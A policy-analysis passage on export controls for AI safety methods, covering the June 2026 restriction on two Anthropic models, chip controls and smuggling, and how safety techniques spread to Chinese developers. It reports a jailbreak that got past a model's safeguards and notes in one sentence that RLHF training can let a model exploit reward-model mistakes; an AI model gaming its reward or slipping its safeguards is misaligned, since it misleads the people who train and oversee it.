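The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the repeal removed both 4E091 and the related rule on foreign-produced weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that BIS kept some other parts of the Diffusion Rule that concern chips.

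Unpublished US weights have no entry on the Commerce Control List, so they generally remain subject to the EAR as EAR99 items. BIS can still restrict them based on the recipient or use, or by sending the exporter a letter. The same is true of most unpublished safety methods. The November rule covers software and technology associated with listed chips, which could matter for a hardware security design, but it doesn't make alignment training or evaluations listed items.

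The repeal probably changed less in practice than it might seem, because the Commerce Department can still apply the controls for military-intelligence uses. The department reportedly relied on those controls instead of 4E091 when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, although 4E091 was still in the regulations.

### Four examples

If a laboratory posts a paper on a new way to resist jailbreaks, the paper counts as published, so the EAR don't apply to it and a reader in any country can download it. If a reader then asks for settings that the authors left out, the authors have to treat their reply as a separate release, because those settings are unpublished. The settings would probably be EAR99 and need no licence, unless the reader worked for a restricted organisation.

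An open-source evaluation tool is also outside the EAR, provided that anyone can get it and pass it on. Some laboratories call software open but make users apply for access or forbid redistribution, and such software may not count as published. Encryption code must meet extra conditions even when it is public. A laboratory that gives a foreign institute a public program together with a private set of cyber tasks has to assess separately whether the tasks need a licence.

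In the third case, an engineer in San Francisco explains an unpublished safeguard to a Chinese colleague who is not a permanent resident. If the explanation includes source code or technology, it is a deemed export to China. The research exclusion doesn't apply, because the company has kept the safeguard proprietary. An ordinary output classifier probably doesn't fit any entry, so the conversation probably needs no licence. But if the engineer shows the colleague how the classifier recognises requests about pathogens by opening the training examples, and those examples contain listed production technology, the company needs a licence, even if the colleague is Canadian. The colleague could still use the finished safeguard, because running a program doesn't by itself reveal the technology behind it.

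A CBRN question set is much harder to send, even to an allied government's institute. The laboratory keeps it secret for good reason, so it can't use the exclusion for published information. It would probably have to divide the set by subject:

- Questions on the design of nuclear weapons may contain Restricted Data, which BIS has no power to release.
- Questions on uranium enrichment may need authorisation from the Energy Department.
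- Material on making chemical or biological agents into weapons may be technical data under the ITAR.
- Material on producing listed pathogens may need a BIS licence for any destination.
- General questions that only stand in for dangerous knowledge are probably EAR99.

The answers are more likely than the questions to count as technology, since a question may reveal very little about how to make a weapon. The laboratory could get permission for one part of the set and not another. It would also have to ask about the institute's staff, because an employee from a third country might need separate authorisation to read the controlled parts. The recipient's status as an ally helps with some of these rules, but the laboratory would still have to check each subject.

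### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, also combines a list of controlled items with rules about use. It treats sending software or technology electronically to someone outside the EU as an export, but exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research. The list largely follows agreements among groups of exporting countries, so those countries would normally have to agree on a description of an AI method before the method was added. Member states can add their own controls. National authorities can also require a licence for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or, in some cases, for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

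The main difference from US law is that the EU regulation has no general deemed export rule for foreigners already in the EU, so a laboratory in Paris can usually explain its safeguards to a Chinese employee without an export licence. The regulation does cover some technical assistance to residents of other countries who are visiting the EU, if the assistance relates to listed items and to the most serious weapons or military uses.

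The UK kept much of the EU system after leaving and applies it alongside the Export Control Order 2008. The rules can also cover electronic transfers and unlisted items that may contribute to weapons programmes. Sharing technology within the country generally needs no licence, unless the person sharing it knows, or the government has warned them, that it is for weapons of mass destruction abroad. The UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme also screens many foreign students and researchers before they begin work in sensitive subjects. This addresses part of the risk covered by the US deemed export rule, but officials vet the person once, at the start, rather than each exchange of information.

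China regulates technology exports more directly, through a government catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. For a restricted technology, a company needs approval before substantive negotiations and a licence after signing the contract. China's Export Control Law of 2020 separately covers dual-use and military items. It applies when Chinese citizens or organisations provide controlled items to foreigners, which makes it closer to the US approach than to the European one.

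The catalogue has named AI technologies since August 2020, when the Chinese government added personalised recommendations based on data analysis and some AI interfaces, including speech recognition. ByteDance was then under US pressure to sell TikTok's American business, and its recommendation algorithm was much of what a buyer would want. ByteDance said it would comply with the new rules. The change gave the Chinese government a say in the sale without any finding that the algorithm was dangerous.

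4E091 sets a numerical threshold, while the Chinese entries describe what a technology is for. Officials could fairly easily describe a safety method by its purpose, but exporters would then depend more on officials to say which versions the entry covered.

### Pending US bills

The Remote Access Security Act would extend BIS's authority to foreign parties that use controlled technology through the cloud. BIS supported the bill, apparently because officials thought they needed the extra power. WilmerHale reports that the bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law by 18 November 2026. By then, BIS had already issued a rule restricting some remote access. The firm considers it unclear whether existing law authorises everything in that rule. For safety techniques, the bill would matter most if a laboratory let a foreign institute use controlled software on the laboratory's own servers.

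Two other bills address AI more directly. The ENFORCE Act, introduced in 2024, would have given BIS clearer authority to control exports of AI systems, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would prohibit exports of AI technology and intellectual property to China, along with much joint research. A ban that broad could cover safety methods whether or not they improved capabilities. Any of these bills still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 would have to be reintroduced.

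## The June 2026 licence requirement on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government used export law to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models that were already on sale. The licence requirement applied to the models and access to them, not to a safety technique. It still matters for techniques because it covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and because research into a safeguard reportedly prompted it.

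### From the executive order to the withdrawal

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). The law firm Spencer Fane represented a company suing over the later restrictions, so its opinions on the case are not neutral.

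Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access, including those on its own staff. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) puts the deadline at 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

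Lutnick relaxed the requirement in a second letter on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5. He exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios, which saw the letter (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He kept the right to change the list at any time. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, places this letter "one week" after the first, but the dates are two weeks apart.

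A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day. Spencer Fane reports that Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to find and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

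In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government testers early access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests than before.

### What is known about the reasons

The government did not publish the first letter, but reporters obtained copies. Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, carried by iTnews, that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. He apparently offered no facts to support this. Bloomberg reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), carried by News Times, that he gave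 no basis for the restrictions beyond the laws he cited.

An unnamed official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Anthropic later confirmed that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

Unnamed sources gave conflicting accounts of the days before the letter. The same official said that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Both accounts could be true if officials changed their minds when they saw the Amazon report.

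Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the fullest official explanation at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government had relied on its own assessment of the risks, and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

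The least-supported claim is that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that this claim comes from a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

### Was the restriction justified?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly defended the government's decision. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that the bypass gave users something close to a working cyber weapon. He also said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when Anthropic refused.

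Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said that less capable models, including a competitor's, could produce the same results. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a process set out in statute. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

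The later test results at least partly favor Anthropic. The company reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of their view, and a strong safeguard can still have one serious flaw. But that assessment is hard to reconcile with the idea that Fable 5 was too dangerous for any foreigner to use.

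Hoefer traces the disagreement to two theories of control. Under the first, a model should be controlled only if it adds something to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, and Anthropic has a good case on that point. Under the second, a dangerous capability is enough to justify control, whatever else is available. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the second theory, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. It is also easier for officials to apply, since they don't have to know what every other model can do. Officials judging a safety technique would have to choose between the same two theories.

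The shutdown also hindered safety work. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, writes about export controls in general. Loose controls let adversaries gain military capabilities, while strict ones cost US companies revenue and push buyers towards foreign alternatives. He finds "no clear better choice" between the two.

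### Is access an export?

Lutnick cited two legal authorities. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, contains the is-informed power for military-intelligence risks.

Neither fits easily. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. The statute requires an interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies. In a letter of 18 June from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Kessler said in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. His reported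 explanation was about is-informed letters in general, so the question about the statute remains open.

It is harder to say what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three possibilities: the model's weights, the dangerous content the model can produce, and any use of the model at all. The table gives the main difficulty with each.

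| What the government would be controlling | Who would need a licence to receive it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who get those answers | The letter names the models, not particular answers |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user and employee | BIS had long advised that remote use of software is not an export |

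The advice in the last row comes from three BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, BIS took the view that a customer who uses cloud software remotely, without receiving technology or source code, has not received an export. Companies have relied on the opinions ever since, and BIS still had them on its website in June.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites BIS's 2016 explanation that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. On that view, letting someone query Fable 5 is not a release either. The government could reply that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But programmers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty,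 and the deemed export rule still excludes object code.

Opponents of the letter can also point to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. Its passage suggests that many members thought BIS lacked authority over remote access. Rozenshtein, writing before the text of the letter was public, called the government's authority plausible. The Harvard essay, written afterwards, calls it "novel and uncertain". The theory about weights looks the strongest of the three, but it can't explain why Anthropic had to cut off ordinary customers.

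If providing access already counts as an export, a laboratory that lets a foreign institute use an evaluation system over the internet might need a licence even without that bill.

### The Legion LegalTech suit

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington, in a case that might have settled the question. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary order to stop enforcement. The company's products depended on Anthropic's models, and its developers include Canadians working in Canada. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

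Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the export statute, and that Fable 5's output counts as "informational materials", which a separate economic sanctions law protects from restriction. The second argument may not have helped much, since Lutnick did not rely on the sanctions law.

Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. As a result, no court ruled on whether access is an export, and the next company to receive such a letter would have to litigate that question from the beginning.

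### Users and laboratory staff

A company that wants to obey a similar order without shutting down has to know where its users are and which of them are foreign persons. An IP address gives a rough location but doesn't show citizenship or permanent residency. The company could collect proof of status when people sign up, but it would then hold sensitive documents on a very large number of users. Customers have the same problem with their own staff. National Law Review warns that a business may have built a model into sales tools, coding software or automated agents, so that foreign employees use it without ever logging in to it.

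The effect on Anthropic's own staff may be more serious for safety work. Deemed export requirements usually depend on the employee's country, but under the June letter Anthropic needed a licence for a Canadian engineer just as for a Chinese one. Rozenshtein warned that a control of this kind could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. He also thought it would make it hard for US companies to attract foreign talent in the longer term.

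The June exemption only partly dealt with this. Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, but the letter kept the restrictions on Fable 5, the version whose safeguards needed repair.

Safety researchers would also be more affected than most employees if a court accepted only the narrow theory. People who study a model's internals often work directly with its weights, which Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both describe as the clearest case of controlled technology. Researchers who test the newest model can't switch to an older one, as programmers usually can, so a laboratory that relies on foreign safety staff would need to ask for exemptions at once.

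### A letter or a published rule

Speed is the main advantage of a letter. Kessler said that BIS can issue an is-informed letter without the sign-off it would need from the State, Defense and Energy departments for a licence application. Months of public consultation would be too slow if a model were about to help an adversary attack a power grid.

But a private letter leaves other developers unsure how serious a jailbreak has to be before BIS acts. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead list the technical features that concern it among its temporary control-list entries, known as the 0Y521 series. BIS could still act quickly, and every developer could read the entry.

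The lack of a threshold could also discourage safety research. If one report of a weak safeguard can take a product off the market, companies may be less willing to let outsiders test their models or to share the findings. There is no evidence yet that this has happened. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The scale would be voluntary, and the government has not said it will base export decisions on it.

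The threat of a letter may be enough to influence other developers. At the government's request, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, and no licence requirement was reported. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. No later is-informed letter to another AI developer is publicly known, but one could exist because BIS sends these letters privately.

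## How long a restriction on methods holds, compared with one on chips

A licence requirement on a method delays a foreign party only until it gets the method some other way. For chips the delay can last years, because the recipient needs physical objects that very few companies can make. For a method the delay may last only months, and it ends once somebody publishes the method.

### How a method spreads

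Methods spread fastest through publication. A laboratory in Hangzhou can read a paper on the day a laboratory in San Francisco posts it, and the EAR don't apply to published material. *AI Diffusion to Low- and Middle Income Countries* (2024) lists academic research, patents and collaboration between companies as the main channels for AI knowledge, and speculates that they work faster than trade in goods.

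Laboratories seem to be publishing less than they did. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observed that leading developers had become reluctant to share even their models' architecture or the amount of computing power used in training. As a result, ways of getting more out of the same computing power were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) noted that developers increasingly kept such methods to themselves for commercial reasons. Neither work counted published papers, and both dealt with methods that make AI more capable or cheaper to train. Safety teams may well be more open, since they often want other developers to adopt their methods.

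A rival can also find a method independently. Laboratories with similar models run into similar faults and read the same literature, so they are likely to try similar repairs. Knowing that a solution exists also helps a great deal. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning, but it did not publish its training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a comparable model, R1, and described its own training method in a paper. This example concerns a method for improving capability rather than safety, and the discovery may not have been purely independent, because OpenAI has said it saw signs that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models.

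People who change jobs take methods with them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a survey which found that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China. Confidentiality agreements can stop a former employee from handing over a document. But US trade secret law doesn't cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience, so a researcher who has spent three years training models to refuse dangerous requests can do the same work elsewhere.

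A product's behaviour reveals some methods more than others. Anyone with an account can send thousands of requests to map roughly what an output classifier blocks, then train a copy on the results. It is much harder to work out how the laboratory produced the classifier's training examples or kept false alarms down. Interpretability tools and internal evaluations leave almost no trace in the product, so a rival can't learn them by using it.

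The remaining way a method can get out is theft. A model's weights fill a very large file, so a company can watch for their theft by monitoring large transfers out of its network, but a method may fit in a single message. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that developers and governments have probably neglected the theft of algorithmic secrets more than the theft of weights.

### Skill that papers leave out

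Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice or personal contact and find hard to put in writing. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell". *Hivemind* (2026), a paper about workplace knowledge in general, gives examples that would be familiar in any AI laboratory: the reasons behind a design, the memory of what failed, and rules of thumb that nobody wrote down. Even colleagues leave much of this unshared, because they are busy and don't know who could use it.

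Nobody seems to have measured how much each technique depends on tacit knowledge, so it has to be inferred from how people carry the technique out. RLHF probably depends heavily on tacit knowledge. The published procedure is to collect human ratings, train a second model to predict them, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. An engineer also has to brief the raters, notice when the language model is exploiting the second model's mistakes instead of giving answers people prefer, and know which setting to change. Running a dangerous-capability test takes similar judgement, because a low score may mean only that the tester prompted the model badly. Protecting weights depends on the habits of a whole organisation.

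Other techniques are easy to learn from a written description. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does much the same job as RLHF without a separate reward model. It trains the language model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely, relative to a reference copy of the model. Its core is one formula, which a competent engineer can code in an afternoon.

When a technique depends on tacit knowledge, its holder has some protection even after the documents leak, and sharing the files without training may give away less than it seems to. A restriction on such a technique should therefore cover training as well as files, because withholding the files achieves little if the laboratory's engineers then spend a month training the recipient's staff.

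### Three techniques that reached Chinese developers

Developers' papers on their own models give some idea of how quickly published safety techniques get used. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) applied RLHF to a general-purpose language model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes chat models also trained with RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and DeepSeek reported using it in *DeepSeek LLM* (2024).

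Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic proposed a third technique in *Constitutional AI*. A model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, and its judgements then replace some of the human ratings. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) cites the approach and describes using DeepSeek-V3's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions.

| Technique | Publication | Documented use in China | Gap |
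|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for general-purpose language models | March 2022 | September 2023 (Qwen) | 18 months |
| DPO | May 2023 | January 2024 (DeepSeek LLM) | 8 months |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | December 2024 (DeepSeek-V3) | 24 months |

DPO spread fastest, which fits the idea that a technique spreads faster when it needs less tacit knowledge, but three cases are too few to establish that. The starting dates are also debatable. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published the basic idea of RLHF in 2017, and counting from then would make the gap more than six years.

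The gaps are also a poor guide to how long a secret would last. All three techniques were public from the start, so the gaps reflect delays in adoption and don't show how long developers would have taken to find the techniques themselves if the original researchers had published nothing. A developer may also have used a technique long before describing it in a report.

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones have a different weakness. They measure when models reach a given level of general capability, which depends on chips, data and engineering as well as methods. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps between four and 14 months. But a developer can match a rival's scores without comparable safeguards, or know a safety method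 and decide not to use it. Seven months is at best a rough indication of how quickly Chinese laboratories absorb technical ideas in general.

### What makes chips easier to restrict

Any number of developers can use a method at once, but a chip can be in only one place, and the capacity one developer is using for training is unavailable to others. A foreign developer that wants twice the computing power needs twice as many chips of the same kind, which gives officials many chances to stop it.

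Officials also have only a few suppliers to watch. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) wrote that a single firm made the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, a few dozen a year at $116 million each. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had more than 90% of the market for chip-making equipment. Flynn thought controls on that equipment would work. He expected controls on general-purpose AI software and untrained algorithms to fail, partly because the companies that wrote the software wanted it to spread.

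Flynn was less confident about chips, and warned that restricting them but not the equipment to make them would encourage China to make its own chips. After US controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, China used a domestic design, and within about a year and a half the machine was the fastest in the world. China has been slower so far to replace foreign AI chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecast that Huawei would produce 2% to 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia from 2025 to 2027. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

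The November 2026 rule, which also removed the control on model weights, depends on being able to count chips. Its limit for data centres serving certain foreign companies is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across all the chips involved. A chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The TPP of Nvidia's H100 is 15,832, so the limit equals just under 758 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) makes the same calculation for other chips. BIS itself did not convert the limit into a number of chips.

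| Chip | Approximate TPP | Number needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The limit is low compared with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. A data centre operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a job between sites, because BIS counts "linked data centers" that share work as one. According to National Law Review, an operator may also need a licence if it later starts renting its existing chips to the companies covered. Operators that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November to get one. The rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, if BIS receives notice, and it doesn't cover chips in data centres inside the United States.

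Exporters have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. Holland & Knight reports a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved entities, in addition to the requirement for Brazil and four countries in South-East Asia.

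An equivalent limit for a method is hard to imagine. Halving a chip shipment halves the computing power it provides, but half of a safety method may be useless or may be all a skilled reader needs. BIS also can't ask a foreign laboratory to account for copies of an idea, or require a licence when its engineers consider a new use for it.

### Smuggling and rented computing power

Chip controls also leak on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and about 870 times the limit in the November rule.

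The researchers estimated the total in two ways. They added up indictments and press investigations into chips diverted on their way to legitimate buyers, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. They also estimated how many sellers were active on China's grey market and how much each sold. The two approaches gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the undetected cases, since the researchers thought anywhere from 10% to 80% of diversion could have been detected.

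Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though trade records can disagree for other reasons.

Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in a low figure, disputes that any of this is significant. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson put diversion at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". But court cases include only what investigators have found and prosecutors have charged, and the percentage depends heavily on the denominator. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power but a third of China's.

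A higher estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which believes that restricted Nvidia hardware needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power has reached China. SemiAnalysis gave no number of chips, but Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* calculates that this would be 1.5 million of the newer B200s or about 2.1 million of the older H200s. Either would provide more computing power than the top of Epoch AI's range. The SemiAnalysis estimate appeared almost a year after Epoch AI's cut-off date, which may account for part of the difference.

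Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad, which Epoch AI's estimate leaves out. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power. Grunewald's main example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. In a late 2025 audit, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any, and Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them. Such renting was generally legal before November, although BIS now says a 2023 rule already prohibited it where a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre.

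The November rule closes part of this gap, but customers may respond by splitting their work between providers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that members of an expert working group considered the case of a customer spreading one large job over about ten clusters. Regulators might then need a limit ten times lower to catch the job, and providers would have to monitor many more ordinary users. The provision on linked data centres deals with this only if someone notices the link.

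A leak in a chip control does limited damage, because a smuggler who gets 1,000 chips into China has to take the same risks again to bring in another 1,000. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the control makes computing power more expensive even when it fails to keep the chips out. By contrast, a method only has to leak once, because every laboratory in the country can then copy it at no extra cost.

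### A simple model of the exclusive period

A little arithmetic shows how much time a control on an unpublished method might buy. Suppose a rival could get the method in two ways: by rediscovering it, at a rate r, or through a leak, at a rate l. Leaks here include theft, departing staff and clues from the product. If both rates are constant and the two events are independent, the rates add up, and the average time until one of them happens is

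1/(r + l).

If rediscovery takes 12 months on average, its rate, r, is 1/12 per month. If a leak takes six months on average, its rate, l, is 1/6. The total is 1/4, so the holder can expect to have the method to itself for four months. A control that halves the rate of leaks lowers l to 1/12 and the total to 1/6, which extends the expected time by two months, to six.

The benefit depends heavily on how hard the method is to find:

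| Average time to rediscovery | Exclusive period without the control | With leaks halved | With no leaks at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 months | 2.4 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 4.0 months | 6.0 months | 12 months |
| 36 months | 5.1 months | 9.0 months | 36 months |

For an easy method, even a perfect control gains only one month. For a very hard one, nearly all the risk comes from leaks, so security matters most. These are averages, and the actual period could be much shorter or longer. In the 12-month case, the chance that the method is still exclusive after a year is about 5% without the control and 14% with it.

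Nobody has measured these rates for a safety technique, and the assumptions are crude. Rediscovery probably gets more likely as a field advances, so r is unlikely to be constant. r also has to cover everyone who might find and publish the method, including people with no connection to either side, because publication by anyone ends the exclusive period. Leaks and rediscovery may not be independent, since a rival can learn where to look from a partial leak. If a technique depends on tacit knowledge, the holder keeps some advantage after a leak while the rival learns to make the method work.

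Another assumption in the model, that the control has no effect on rediscovery, could easily be wrong. When a government announces that a method needs a licence, a rival learns that the method is worth having. If the rival then searches twice as hard and r rises to 1/6, the period falls back to four months and the control has achieved nothing. Flynn warned that broad controls could drive foreign researchers out of US companies. If some of them then joined a rival, leaks would increase as well.

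### The argument that withholding is futile

DeepSeek needed only four months to produce R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's, even though OpenAI had withheld its method. This gives some support to the objection that China's researchers will find most methods anyway. Elmgren replied in RAND's commentary that even a lead of months could matter if progress speeds up.

Whether the reply works depends on what else speeds up. If AI tools let the leading laboratory do research three times as fast, while rediscovery and leaks continue at their old rates, the model's four-month exclusive period gives the laboratory 12 months' worth of progress at the old pace. That would be a serious advantage, but the rival may have similar tools. If rediscovery also becomes three times as fast, the exclusive period shrinks to 2.4 months, worth about seven months of progress. If leaks speed up equally, the period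 is only 1.3 months, and the laboratory makes the same four months' worth of progress as it would have without the tools. Elmgren's point therefore holds best when the leader gains much more from faster research than its rivals do, for instance because it has far more chips, so a successful chip control would make a lead in methods more valuable.

A lead also matters only as far as the method adds to capability. Four months of exclusive use could matter a great deal for an interpretability finding that leads to a more efficient design. Exclusive use of a classifier that blocks questions about explosives adds very little to the leader's capability, so faster progress doesn't strengthen the case for withholding the classifier.

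The futility argument is weakest for specific sensitive material. A foreign institute with good chemists could write its own test of whether an AI model can help someone make a nerve agent, perhaps within months. But its questions would differ, and the original answer key would stay secret until somebody leaked it. In the model, r is close to zero for the key, so a laboratory that keeps it on a few well-guarded machines might hold it back for years.

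## Whether a safer rival is worth helping

A government may do better to share a method with a rival, even if it could withhold it for months. The United States faced this choice with permissive action links (PALs), locks that stop people from using a nuclear weapon without a code. In the 1960s it told the Soviet Union about them, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans. It later refused to share them with China and Pakistan.

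### Five premises

The case for sharing depends on five claims: an accident abroad can harm the sender, the recipient lacks the technique, the recipient would use it, using it would lower the total risk, and it would increase safety more than it increases the recipient's capability.

RAND names three kinds of AI risk that could cross borders: the spread of dangerous biotechnology, crises that start when autonomous military systems fail, and large accidents in systems the world economy depends on. But most AI failures are smaller. If a scheduling model breaks down in a Chinese hospital, the harm stays in China, and a hard-headed American official might welcome a rival's setback. The claim about accidents therefore supports sharing only techniques that prevent failures that would cross borders.

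RAND also wrote in January 2025 that the United States clearly led China in technical safety. That judgement is now almost two years old, and Chinese developers already use published methods such as RLHF and DPO, so the techniques they lack are probably unpublished. Schmidt Sciences quotes Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, on China's "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power. That record doesn't prove that China can make language models safe, but it is a reason to check what a recipient already has, because sharing a technique it already has does little good or harm.

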